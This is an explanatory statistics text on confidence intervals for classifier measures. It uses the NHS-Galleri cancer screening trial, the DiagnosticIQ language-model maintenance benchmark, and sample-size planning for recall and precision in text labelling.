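| Positive predictive value | 937 of 1,801 | 52.0% | 49.7–54.3% | 4.6 |
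| Sensitivity | 937 of 3,051 | 30.7% | 29.1–32.4% | 3.3 |
| Specificity | 193,231 of 194,095 | 99.55% | 99.52–99.58% | 0.06 |
| Negative predictive value | 193,231 of 195,345 | 98.92% | 98.87–98.96% | 0.09 |

Nearly 200,000 tests produced only 1,801 positive results. Positive predictive value, the ratio that matters most to a person with a positive result, is calculated from those results alone, so it is the least precise of the four ratios. Its interval is nearly 80 times as wide as the one for specificity. About half of the positive results led to a cancer diagnosis, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points, which is still precise enough for most purposes.

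### People and tests

In the NHS-Galleri trial, 1,801 of 197,146 tests were positive, or 0.91%. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* gives this figure as the percentage of people who had a positive result, but the tested group had only 71,122 people, most of whom had three tests.

Between 1.7% and 2.6% of the people tested had a positive result at some point in the three years, two to three times the advertised share. Neal and colleagues left people out of later rounds once they had a cancer diagnosis, so the 680 people whose cancers the test detected in the first two rounds do not overlap with the 561 who had a positive result in the third. At least 1,241 people therefore had a positive result, and at most 1,801 did.

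The same rule means that the 3,051 cancers belong to 3,051 different people, so repeated testing does not affect the interval for sensitivity. But the same person could have more than one false positive, because people without a cancer diagnosis came back the next year, and whatever caused the first false alarm may still have been there. In the worst case, the same 300 or so people had a false alarm every year. That would not change anyone's conclusions, but it would make the interval for specificity about 1.7 times as wide (99.50% to 99.61%) and the one for predictive value about 1.4 times as wide (roughly 49% to 55%).

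### Cancers among the false positives

The trial's definition of a false positive matters about as much as the sampling error. The registry records new cancers but not recurrences, so a test that detected a recurrence counted as a false positive. A pathologist who reviewed the records found 36 such cases over the three rounds. Counting them as true positives raises the predictive value from 52.0% to 54.0% overall, and from 34.9% to 50.4% among people with a history of cancer.

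The predictive value also depends on the 12-month limit. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer in one of the next two rounds. At the trial's average rate, about nine would have been diagnosed by coincidence. In 44 of the 54, the cancer was in an organ that the first-round test had indicated, so many of those tests had probably detected a real tumour that doctors could not yet find. Counting all 54 as true positives would raise the first-round predictive value from 58.0% to 65.5%, although some of the cancers may have started later.

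### A denominator that the test decides

Investigators can plan to test 70,000 people but can't control how many will test positive. At the sensitivity and specificity found in the 2021 study of recruited patients, and assuming that 1.5% of people would be diagnosed with cancer within a year, the 197,146 tests in NHS-Galleri would have produced about 2,450 positive results. The actual number was about a quarter lower.

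Once the results are known, the binomial model applies to the 1,801 positive results as usual. Planning is harder, because a company that raises the threshold for a positive result will usually improve the predictive value but have fewer positive results from which to measure it.

Dividing the positives further leaves fewer cases behind each estimate. Neal and colleagues also give a predictive value for each organ that the test names as the source. The value is 93.3% for the ovary and 20.0% for bone and soft tissue. The test named bone and soft tissue only five times in three years, and a cancer diagnosis followed one of those predictions, so the interval runs from 3.6% to 62.4%.

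### Predictive value from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Predictive values also depend on prevalence, and a formula shows by how much. In a screened population, the share of people who have cancer and test positive is sensitivity × prevalence. The share who have no cancer but test positive is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The positive predictive value is the first share divided by the sum of both:

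PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the trial, cancer was diagnosed after 3,051 of 197,146 tests, a prevalence of 1.55%. True positives made up 0.475% of all tests and false positives 0.438%, so the positive predictive value is again 52.0%.

*Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection* examines predictive value at prevalences of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and concludes that it depends most strongly on prevalence and specificity. At those prevalences, the trial's sensitivity and specificity give predictive values of 6%, 41% and 88%.

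This is why researchers cannot take a predictive value directly from a study that recruits patients and healthy people separately. In the 2021 study, 69% of the participants had cancer because the investigators had recruited them that way. The study had 1,453 true positives and about 6 false positives, so 99.6% of its positive results were correct (Wilson interval 99.1% to 99.8%). If the investigators had recruited ten times as many healthy people, that figure would have fallen to about 96% without any change in the test.

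Klein and colleagues adjusted the results to the cancer rates and stages found among Americans aged 50 to 79. This gave a predictive value of 44.4%, with an interval from 28.6% to 79.9%, instead of the unadjusted 99.6%.

### Six false alarms

Why is that interval so wide when the study had more than 4,000 participants? A simpler calculation, which leaves out the adjustment for stage, shows where the uncertainty comes from. It takes the study's sensitivity of 51.5%, its specificity of 1,248/1,254 and a prevalence of 1.5%:

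0.515 × 0.015 / (0.515 × 0.015 + 0.00478 × 0.985) = 62%

The interval for specificity runs from 98.96% to 99.78%, less than one percentage point, but putting its two ends into the formula gives predictive values of 43% and 78%. With the published limits, which are rounded to 99.0% and 99.8%, the predictive values are 44% and 80%.

The interval for sensitivity, from 49.6% to 53.3%, is more than four times as wide as the one for specificity. Yet moving from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the calculated predictive value only from 61% to 63%.

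The ratio of true to false positives is proportional to sensitivity and inversely proportional to the false-positive rate, so a 40% error in the false-positive rate changes the ratio by a similar amount. As with the interval cancers in the mammography trial, the relative standard error of a rare event's rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. This gives 41% for the false-positive rate, which is based on 6 false positives, while the relative standard error of the sensitivity, based on 1,453 detected cancers, is 1.8%.

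Nearly all of the uncertainty about predictive value thus comes from the 1,254 people without cancer, so recruiting more than the 2,823 patients with cancer would not have helped. To estimate a predictive value of 62% to within 5 percentage points either way, the study would have needed about 85 false positives, which at its false-positive rate would require about 18,000 people without cancer.

The central estimate also depends on the assumed prevalence, which the study could not measure. It falls from 62% to 52% if the prevalence is 1% instead of 1.5%.

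### Simulating the uncertainty

Carrying one interval through a formula works when a single quantity accounts for most of the uncertainty. When several quantities are uncertain, combining the worst sensitivity with the worst specificity exaggerates the range, since both are rarely so far off at once. *Classifier uncertainty* (Tötsch and Hoffmann, 2020) offers a better method. It gives prevalence, sensitivity and specificity each their own beta distribution, obtained from a uniform prior and the observed counts. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the predictive value (or any other measure calculated from a confusion matrix) and repeats this 20,000 times to get a credible interval.

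Keeping the three separate lets a user treat the study's prevalence as exact if the investigators fixed the share of patients in advance, or replace it with the prevalence in the population where the test will be used. For the 2021 study, with prevalence set to 1.5%, the method gives an interval from about 43% to 77%. This is almost the same as the earlier interval because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity.

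Caelen's earlier method simulated new confusion matrices with as many cases as the original and calculated the measures from those. Tötsch and Hoffmann prove that this roughly doubles the variance, because it adds the chance errors of a second test to the uncertainty left by the first. They still recommend it for predicting what another laboratory would find if it repeated the test with the same number of cases.

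Tötsch and Hoffmann applied their method to 24 published classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, with test sets of 8 to 350 cases. Only one had been published with confidence intervals. The credible intervals for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity were often more than 20 percentage points wide and sometimes more than 60. Four classifiers had a considerable chance of being worse than guessing, meaning that their true sensitivity and specificity add up to less than 100%. Three of those four came from researchers who had also published an alternative that they preferred. The fourth had recognised 28 of 37 positive cases but only 3 of 7 negative ones, and the journal version of *Classifier uncertainty* puts its chance of being worse than guessing at 14%. Tötsch and Hoffmann found the classifiers through an image search for confusion matrices, so the 24 are not a representative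 sample, as they acknowledge.

One of the classifiers estimates the purity of cocaine. It labelled all 26 high-purity samples correctly, but also labelled 2 of 8 low-purity samples as high. The credible interval is 89% to almost 100% for its sensitivity and 43% to 95% for its specificity. In countries such as Spain, prosecutors may treat high purity as a sign of trafficking, so a false positive could contribute to a wrongful conviction. In the test, 26 of the 28 samples labelled "high" (93%) were of high purity, but so were three-quarters of all the samples. Tötsch and Hoffmann do not estimate how often the method would mislead a court, because they do not know the share of high-purity samples in criminal cases. If that share were half, the observed sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 80%, with a range of 64% to 95% from the uncertainty in specificity alone.

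For planning, they derive a rule of thumb that the interval for a ratio is at most about 2/√n wide. For the 1,801 positive results in NHS-Galleri, the rule gives 4.7 percentage points, close to the actual 4.6. For specificity it gives 0.45 points, far wider than the actual 0.06, because it assumes the worst case of a ratio near 50%.

Recalculating a test's predictive value for a different prevalence is accurate only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the trial, the false-positive rate rose with age, from 0.18% for people in their fifties to 0.76% for people in their seventies. True positives also rose, from 0.18% to 0.78% of tests, so about half of the positive results were correct in both groups. Someone who adjusted only for prevalence, using the overall false-positive rate of 0.45% for both groups, would have calculated predictive values of about 29% and 64%.

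### What chance cannot explain

Tötsch and Hoffmann warn that their intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of test cases and are probably often too optimistic. The fall in Galleri's sensitivity, from 51.5% in the 2021 study to 30.7% in the trial, illustrates what such intervals leave out. The standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points, so the gap of 21 points is more than 16 standard errors. Both sensitivity figures have narrow intervals, and both intervals may be correct for the different groups of people tested.

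The cancer patients in the 2021 study already had a diagnosis or a strong suspicion of cancer when they gave blood. In the trial, participants could give blood up to a year before their diagnosis, when some tumours were smaller and others may not have existed yet. Neal and colleagues therefore call their measure "episode sensitivity", the share of cancers diagnosed during the follow-up period for which the test was positive at the start of that period.

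The trial also had a different mix of cancers, with prostate cancer accounting for a third of those the test missed. The mix explains only part of the drop in sensitivity, because sensitivity also fell within single cancer types. For lung cancer, it fell from 74.8% in the 2021 study to 50% in the trial (127 of 253), and for colorectal cancer, from 82% to 59%. A review of similar tests for ovarian cancer, *DNA methylation biomarkers for early detection of ovarian cancer*, also warns that performance may fall substantially on blood taken before diagnosis.

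Specificity held up much better. *Can Circulating Tumor DNA Support a Successful Screening Test*, a commentary on the 2021 study, called the 99.5% specificity impressive if it proved true in screening. The trial found 99.55%, which settles the question for this population. The trial's predictive value of 52.0% falls within the range of 43% to 78% calculated from the 2021 study, but that calculation used a sensitivity far too high for screening. The range still included the trial's value because the 2021 study had only six false alarms, which made the range wide.

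Predictive value also changed during the trial.

| Round | Cancers per 100 tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.60 | 37.2% | 99.56% | 58.0% (419 of 722) | 54.4–61.6% |
| Second | 1.49 | 27.1% | 99.60% | 50.4% (261 of 518) | 46.1–54.7% |
| Third | 1.54 | 26.7% | 99.50% | 45.8% (257 of 561) | 41.7–49.9% |

The 12-point drop from the first round to the third is 4.4 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. The drop from the second to the third is only 1.5 standard errors, so the decline may have levelled off after the first round.

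Neal and colleagues had expected a decline. The first round of any screening programme finds cancers that have built up undetected over several years, and later rounds find mostly those that have become detectable since the previous test. The number of cancers per 100 tests hardly changed, however, so lower prevalence explains little of the drop. Most of it came from lower sensitivity. The third round's predictive value was 45.8%. It would have been 54.0% with the first round's sensitivity, 48.9% with the first round's specificity, and 46.8% with the first round's prevalence.

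The pooled interval of 49.7% to 54.3% describes an average over three rounds, and it contains neither the first round's 58.0% nor the third round's 45.8%. For someone taking the test for the first time, 58.0% is the better guide. It also agrees with the result of PATHFINDER 2, a North American study with a single round of testing. LabMedica's *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening* reports that 173 of that study's 287 positive results were cancers, which is 60.3%, with a Wilson interval from 54.5% to 65.8%. For someone who takes the test every year, the 48.0% from the second and third rounds together is more relevant.

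### Negative results

The negative predictive value was 98.92%, but a test that always came back negative would have had a value of 98.45%, because that share of all the tests came from people who had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. A cancer diagnosis followed within a year of 1.08% of negative Galleri results, compared with 1.55% of all tests, so the risk was about 30% lower after a negative result. Neal and colleagues caution that a negative result does not rule out any particular cancer and that people should continue with their usual screening.

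## Overall and class-averaged accuracy in an industrial maintenance benchmark

In the Galleri studies, pooled sensitivity depended on the mix of cancers among the patients. Class-averaged accuracy does not depend on the mix of classes, but it is less precise, because the smallest classes have the least certain results and count as much as the largest. A benchmark for language models that reports both kinds of average shows how much less precise it can be.

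### From alarms to multiple-choice questions

Large buildings use rules that raise an alarm when sensor readings look wrong, and a technician then has to work out what to check or repair. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on this step with 6,690 multiple-choice questions about 16 types of equipment. One question describes a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours, and offers four explanations. The correct one is an oil heater, which keeps the lubricant warm while the machine is idle.

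About 58% of the questions concern air handlers, the units that condition and circulate air in a building. Chillers account for 7%, boilers for 6%, and the other 13 equipment types for the remaining 29%. De Silva and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose because air handlers are the most common equipment at most sites.

Software generated the questions from 118 rules that engineers had written, so the 58% is not a share of real alarms. If a rule requires "A or B" together with C, the software writes separate questions for A with C and for B with C. The air-handler rules contain 54 of the 72 "or"s, which helps explain why air handlers account for 55 of the rules (47%) but 58% of the questions.

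The classes here are types of equipment. Each question names the type, so the model doesn't have to predict it, but the arithmetic is the same as for classes that a classifier predicts.

### The variance of a weighted average

Suppose there are K classes. Class c has n_c of the N test cases and a true accuracy of p_c, so its observed accuracy has variance p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c. Both overall and class-averaged accuracy multiply each class's observed accuracy by a weight w_c and add up the results. The classes are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by w_c²:

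variance = Σ w_c² · p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c

For overall accuracy, the weight is the class's share of the test cases, n_c/N. For class-averaged accuracy, it is 1/K. This gives

overall accuracy: variance = (1/N²) · Σ n_c · p_c(1 − p_c)

class-averaged accuracy: variance = (1/K²) · Σ p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c

A class with a small n_c contributes little to the first sum but a lot to the second. If every class has the same accuracy p, the first formula reduces to p(1 − p)/N.

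In a hypothetical test, one class has 990 cases and the other has 10, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80% in both.

| | Overall accuracy | Class-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Share of the variance from the 10 cases | 1% | 99% |
| Effect of one more error among the 10 | −0.1 points | −5 points |
| Effect of getting none of the 10 right instead of 8 | −0.8 points | −40 points |

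A classifier that got every case in the small class wrong would lose less than one standard error of overall accuracy, so nobody would notice the failure from that figure alone. The class average would reveal it, but that average also changes by 5 points whenever one of the ten cases switches between right and wrong. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to performance measures for image analysis, notes that averaging over classes weights each error by the inverse of its class's prevalence. Here, an error in the small class counts 99 times as much as one in the large class.

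When a classifier is equally accurate on every class, its class-averaged accuracy is as precise as it would be with K²/Σ(1/n_c) cases spread evenly over the classes, where K is the number of classes and n_c is the number of cases in class c. For two classes with 990 and 10 cases, that is 4/(1/990 + 1/10), or about 40. Doubling the large class to 1,980 cases would leave the standard error at 6.3 points, while adding ten cases to the small class would reduce it to 4.5.

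De Silva and colleagues also gave 40 of their questions to nine engineering practitioners, whose results show the same effect. The questions covered ten types of equipment, three of which had only one question each. All nine practitioners answered the boiler question correctly, and none answered the power distribution unit question correctly. Their overall accuracy was 45%, and the class average works out at 49%. If all nine had answered the power distribution unit question correctly, overall accuracy would have risen to 47.5% and the class average to 59%.

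### Intervals for the class average

Using observed accuracies in the variance formula causes the same problem as in the Wald interval. If the classifier gets all 10 cases in the small class right, the estimated variance for that class is zero, and the estimated standard error of the class average is 0.6 points. Yet a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% in that class would get all 10 right in about one test out of 18.

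*Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) describes a Bayesian alternative that gives each class's accuracy its own beta distribution and combines these into a distribution for the average. With uniform priors, 792 correct out of 990 in one class and 8 out of 10 in the other give a 95% credible interval of about 64% to 87%. The normal approximation gives 67.5% to 92.5%, which is too high at both ends under these priors.

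In simulations based on 12 medical image classification tasks, André and colleagues found that confidence intervals for class-averaged measures need more cases than those for pooled measures before their coverage is reliable. A class average also has a wider interval.

### What 6,690 questions are worth

De Silva and colleagues calculate Wilson intervals for overall accuracy. For the class average, they use the Wilson interval for each type of equipment to get a variance, then combine the variances using the formula above. The table shows five of the models, with the half-widths of their 95% intervals.

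| Model | Overall accuracy | Class-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.76% ± 1.00 | 73.59% ± 2.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.86% ± 1.03 | 73.27% ± 2.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.92% ± 1.02 | 72.74% ± 1.94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.44% ± 1.14 | 53.14% ± 2.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.33% ± 1.17 | 61.67% ± 2.09 |

Llama 3.3 70B gives the cleanest comparison because its overall and class-averaged accuracies are nearly equal, so p(1 − p) hardly differs between them. The interval for its class-averaged accuracy is 1.79 times as wide as the interval for its overall accuracy (2.09/1.17). The class average is therefore about as precise as it would be with 6,690/1.79², or about 2,100, questions spread evenly across the equipment types. That is about 130 questions per type, compared with the benchmark's average of 418. A similar calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 1,500 questions in total.

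Most of the roughly 3,900 air-handler questions add almost no precision to the class-averaged accuracy. Deleting nine out of ten of them would widen its uncertainty interval by only about 1%.

### Can the benchmark separate the top three models?

The class-averaged accuracies of the three best models are within 0.85 points of each other, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the three scores are not statistically distinguishable.

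For overall accuracy, they state that the top intervals do not overlap, but their own figures show a slight overlap. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 76.76%, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro ends at 76.94%. Overlap is a poor test anyway. If the two results were independent, the gap of 1.84 points would be 2.5 standard errors, which would normally count as a real difference. (The models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison is better still.)

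A more serious problem is that each rule produced an average of 57 questions, and a model that recognises the rule tends to get many of them right. De Silva and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant explanation or action, treating each rule's accuracy as one data point. The intervals became 3.2 times as wide. A paired test of the top two models gave a p-value of 0.51, and no pair among the four closest models differed significantly at the 0.05 level. They conclude that the benchmark cannot separate the leading models, whichever average is used.

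They also estimate that the 5,180 questions are worth only about 130 independent ones, which seems too pessimistic. With 130 questions, the interval for the leading model would be about 7.4 points either way, but the interval they calculate from the rules is 3.85 points either way, which corresponds to about 475 questions. The estimate of 130 assumes a correlation of 0.9 between answers within a rule. At that level, a model would get nearly every rule entirely right or entirely wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model.

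Shared rules affect the class average even more than overall accuracy. Fans, lighting, plate-and-frame heat exchangers and backup power supplies have one rule each, so four of the 118 rules determine a quarter of the class average. De Silva and colleagues recommend averaging the rules within each type and then averaging the types. If accuracy varies equally from rule to rule in every type, the formula K²/Σ(1/n_c), counting rules instead of questions, shows that this score is as precise as one based on 38 rules spread evenly across the types. The four types with a single rule account for 60% of its variance. For the leading model, the 95% interval would be about ±6.7 points, three times the published half-width for its class average.

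### Choosing the weights

| Average | Weight of each class | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Its share of the test cases | Accuracy on new cases with the same mix as the test |
| Class-averaged accuracy | 1/K | Mean accuracy over the classes, common or rare |
| Reweighted accuracy | Its expected share in use | Accuracy at a site with that mix |

The choice between overall and class-averaged accuracy can change the result by far more than the sampling error. De Silva and colleagues compared the language models with simple programs that choose the option whose wording is closest to the question. The best of these programs had a class-averaged accuracy of 52.7%, close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 53.1%, but its overall accuracy was only 41.4%, compared with Gemini's 65.4%. The two averages together show that Gemini must have done much better on some of the common equipment and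 worse on some of the rare equipment, which neither average shows alone.

Some researchers choose overall accuracy or another pooled score because it is steadier than a class average. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) uses a pooled score as its main measure because several of its categories have very few cases, which makes class averages unstable. This is reasonable if the test set has the same mix as the letters the system will process. But class averages are unstable because there is too little evidence about the rare classes, and switching to a pooled score only hides that. If performance on rare classes matters, more of those cases need to be collected.

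The class average gives backup power supplies the same weight as air handlers, although few users encounter all classes equally often. It also depends on how the testers define the classes. DiagnosticIQ lists plate-and-frame heat exchangers separately from other heat exchangers, and merging the two would change every model's class average even though the models' answers stayed the same.

A manager who knows the mix of alarms at a site can use that mix as the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 81.2% of the air-handler questions correctly. Since these make up 58% of the benchmark and its overall accuracy was 77.8%, it must have answered about 73% of the others correctly. If air handlers caused only 20% of the alarms at a site, and the other types kept their relative shares, its expected accuracy there would be

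0.20 × 81.2% + 0.80 × 73% ≈ 75%

With 90% air handlers, it would be about 80%. Using the 20% and 80% in the variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 points either way, compared with 1.0 for overall accuracy, if all the questions were independent. When accuracy is the same in every class, weights that match the test set give the smallest possible variance, so any other mix makes the estimate less precise. The loss of precision is greatest when a class is common at the site but rare in the test. For example, a data centre might get most of its alarms from computer-room air conditioners, which supplied only 280 of the 5,180 questions in the rule analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 65% on this equipment, so both of its published averages would be too high for such a site.

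Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, describe the same kind of reweighting for two-class medical classifiers. Each case is weighted by its class's expected share of future cases divided by that class's share of the test. If half the test cases are ill but only a tenth of future patients will be, each ill case counts 0.2 times and each healthy one 1.8 times. The method assumes that the cases within each class look the same in the test and in future use. That assumption failed for Galleri, whose sensitivity was lower in screening even within single types of cancer. Because the reweighting corrects for only one known mix of classes, Flores and colleagues propose averaging performance over a range of plausible mixes when the future mix is uncertain.

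The weights can also represent money. The engineers had estimated how much each rule saves when a technician takes the right action. De Silva and colleagues added up these savings over each model's correct answers. At the lower end of the estimates, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total was about 3% higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, although Gemini had answered fewer questions correctly.

If developers report the number of test cases and correct answers for each class, readers can calculate all three averages and their intervals, so developers do not have to guess which weights readers will want. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) accepts weighted averages if the weights are reported, but adds that locating the errors takes results for each class. In its example, a classifier has an overall accuracy of 80.0% and a class average of 74.4%, and only the results for each class show that it misses half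 of one class.

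## Finding rare statements in text: recall, precision and F1

In the maintenance benchmark, a few rare classes made the class average imprecise. Researchers who study text often care only about a rare class. A psychologist might want to find every expression of hopelessness in a set of therapy transcripts, where perhaps one remark in ten or one in a hundred qualifies. Language models can now label the texts, and the researchers check the models' labels against a sample labelled by hand.

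They usually report recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), counting a text as positive if it contains the statement.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search of PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature, for peer-reviewed articles that used language models and reported measures such as recall, precision and F1. Fewer than half of the articles gave a confidence interval or standard error for these measures.

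### Recall from 300 texts, not 2,000

In Anglin's main example, researchers label 2,000 texts by hand and find that 300 are positive. The model finds 264 of those, so its recall is 88%. The Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%, or about 3.7 percentage points either way. Using all 2,000 texts as the denominator would understate that margin as 1.4 points.

A sample of 200 texts with the same share of positives would contain only 30. A recall of 88% would then have an interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. (No whole number out of 30 gives exactly 88%, since 26 is 86.7% and 27 is 90%.)

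Suppose the model also wrongly flags 66 of the 1,700 negative texts in the sample of 2,000. It has then flagged 330 texts, 264 of them positive, so its precision is 80%, with an interval from 75.4% to 84.0%.

### How many texts to label

Researchers can work out how many texts they need before they start. They choose a half-width, which is how far the interval may extend on either side, and guess the model's recall. They then look up how many positive texts this requires and divide that number by the share of texts that are positive. The table gives some of the numbers Anglin calculated using a bootstrap method explained below.

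| Expected recall | ±10 points, 95% level | ±5 points, 95% level | ±2.5 points, 95% level | ±5 points, 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,282 | 224 |
| 80% | 60 | 243 | 978 | 170 |
| 90% | 36 | 138 | 547 | 99 |
| 95% | 23 | 78 | 297 | 56 |

Anglin works through an example at the 90% confidence level. If researchers expect a recall of 90% and want to estimate it to within 5 percentage points either way, they need 99 positive texts. If a quarter of all texts are positive, they have to label 99/0.25 = 396 texts. At the more usual 95% level, they need 138 positives, which means labeling 552 texts. If only one text in a hundred is positive, they have to label 13,800 texts to get those 138 positives.

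A random sample of 396 texts will contain fewer than 99 positives almost half the time, but labelling about 455 gives a 95% chance of getting at least 99. The researchers can also keep drawing texts at random until they have 99 positives, which takes 396 texts on average. If they plan for a recall of 90% and the model achieves 80%, 138 positives give a half-width of 6.7 points instead of 5.

When statements are very rare, the amount of labelling needed becomes a problem for regulators. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall, because plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare. But if 2 posts in 1,000 contain hate speech,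 someone would have to label about 69,000 randomly chosen posts to find 138 that do.

An estimate's margin of error depends on the number of cases labelled, and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. If a type of harmful content appears in 2% of posts, 1,000 random posts will contain about 20 examples, whether the corpus has 98,000 posts or 98 million. Some researchers nonetheless set the sample size as a share of the corpus. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, used human labels for 1,000 of about 98,000 posts and cites simulation evidence that about 1% is enough when the labellers agree well.

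*IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, uses the standard formula for a proportion to set its sample size, n = z² · p(1 − p)/e², where e is the half-width of the confidence interval. With p = 0.5, the worst case, and e = 0.05, this gives 385 query-song pairs for people to check. The benchmark then reports precision separately for each of four relevance labels. If the pairs are spread evenly, each label has about 96, and the worst-case half-width is 10 percentage points instead of the planned 5.

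### Formulas for the other ratios

The same reasoning works for any ratio once its denominator is expressed as a share of the whole test set. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the total number of cases, N. In the table, φ is the prevalence and SE is the largest acceptable standard error (the half-width of a 95% interval divided by 1.96).

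| Ratio | Total cases needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | accuracy · (1 − accuracy) / SE² |
| Recall (sensitivity) | recall · (1 − recall) / (SE² · φ) |
| Specificity | specificity · (1 − specificity) / (SE² · (1 − φ)) |
| Precision (PPV) | precision² · (1 − precision) / (SE² · φ · recall) |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | NPV · (1 − NPV) / (SE² · [specificity · (1 − φ) + φ · (1 − recall)]) |

The formula for precision contains a square because the number of flagged texts itself depends on precision. A test set of N texts has N · φ · recall true positives, and dividing by precision gives the number flagged. Take again a corpus in which a quarter of the texts are positive, and suppose the researchers expect a recall of 90% and a precision of 80%. For a half-width of 5 points, SE is 0.0255, and

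N = 0.8² × 0.2 / (0.0255² × 0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 875

Recall needed only 552 texts, so here precision determines the size of the test set.

Whittle and colleagues apply the formulas to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. For intervals 10 points wide, they need 42 patients for sensitivity, 338 for specificity, 385 for accuracy, 423 for positive predictive value and 933 for negative predictive value. The last number is so large because, at the threshold they chose, the model labels only about 9% of patients as safe.

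The sample size of 42 patients for sensitivity is too low because the formula uses the Wald interval and the expected sensitivity is 98.8%. About 19 of the 42 patients would deteriorate, and the model would most likely identify all of them, which gives a Wilson interval about 17 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 102 patients. Whittle and colleagues report that the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula, also leads to 42. But with 19 patients, their version of it gives an interval about 27 points wide. The error does no harm in their example because they recommend using the largest sample size any measure requires.

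### Adding positive texts on purpose

Researchers can avoid labelling thousands of negative texts by building a test set with extra positives. This narrows the interval for recall but distorts precision. The table compares the earlier random sample of 2,000 texts with an enriched set of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative texts. In both sets, the model finds 88% of the positives and wrongly flags 3.9% of the negatives.

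| | Random sample | Enriched set, raw | Enriched set, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 264 of 300 | 880 of 1,000 | 880 of 1,000 |
| False positives | 66 | 39 | 39, counted as 221 |
| Recall | 88% (83.8–91.2%) | 88% (85.8–89.9%) | 88% (85.8–89.9%) |
| Precision | 80% (75.4–84.0%) | 95.8% (94.3–96.9%) | 79.9% (74.5–84.4%) |

The raw precision of 95.8% is wrong despite its narrow interval. The error has the same cause as the inflated predictive value in the 2021 Galleri study, where most participants had cancer.

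Reweighting corrects the error. The original corpus has 1,700 negatives for every 300 positives, and the enriched set has one for one, so each false positive should count 1,700/300 = 5.67 times. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes the simplest version of this method, which is to count the false positives in a random subset of the negatives and scale the count up. The reweighted interval for precision is slightly wider than the one from the random sample, although both sets have 2,000 texts, because it depends on 39 false positives instead of 66. (It comes from a normal approximation for the logarithm of the odds.)

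Reweighting cannot help if the extra positives are unusually easy for the model to detect. Suppose the researchers add 700 positives to the random sample, all from texts the model has already flagged. The model has found all of these by definition, so its apparent recall rises from 88% to 96.4% (964 of 1,000). Collecting positives with a keyword search has a similar effect if positives containing those keywords are easier for the model to detect.

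In stratified sampling, researchers divide the corpus into bands by the model's score, label some texts from every band, and weight each labeled text by the number of texts it represents in the corpus. Wei and colleagues recommend this method for content moderation because it estimates recall without bias and with far fewer labels.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares two ways of sampling paragraphs from the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes on its interviews with businesses. A language model gives each paragraph a score for whether it is about wages. Only about 7% score above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 of them. The bank simulated 400,000 paragraphs and drew 1,000 samples of 600 with each method. One method chose paragraphs completely at random, and the other took 60 from each of ten score bands.

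| | True value | Spread, random sampling | Spread, 60 per band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.0% | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Precision | 90.8% | 4.5 points | 3.6 points |
| F1 | 92.8% | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |

The bank calls these spreads variances, but they match the standard deviations that the binomial formula gives for about 42 paragraphs. To get a spread of 1.4 points for recall by random sampling, the bank would have to label about 3,500 paragraphs instead of 600. Precision improves less, because most of its gain comes from having 60 high-scoring paragraphs instead of 42.

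The gain in recall depends on the simulation's assumption, based on spot checks, that low-scoring paragraphs are hardly ever about wages. The lowest band holds about 70% of all paragraphs. If the bank labelled 60 paragraphs from that band and found none about wages, then by the rule of three up to 5% of the band, or 3.5% of the whole corpus, could still be about wages. Recall could then be as low as about 62%. A random sample of 600 would include about 420 paragraphs from the lowest band, and finding none about wages among them would rule out a recall below about 88%. Labelling equal numbers from each band is therefore a poor choice when the main worry is positives that the model scores very low.

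The bank also checked precision for 14 topics by reading ten high-scoring paragraphs for each. Sampling from flagged texts is an efficient way to measure precision, but it does not measure recall. The results ranged from 3 of 10 for "financing conditions" to 10 of 10 for four topics, including wages. The Wilson intervals for those two results are 11% to 60% and 72% to 100%.

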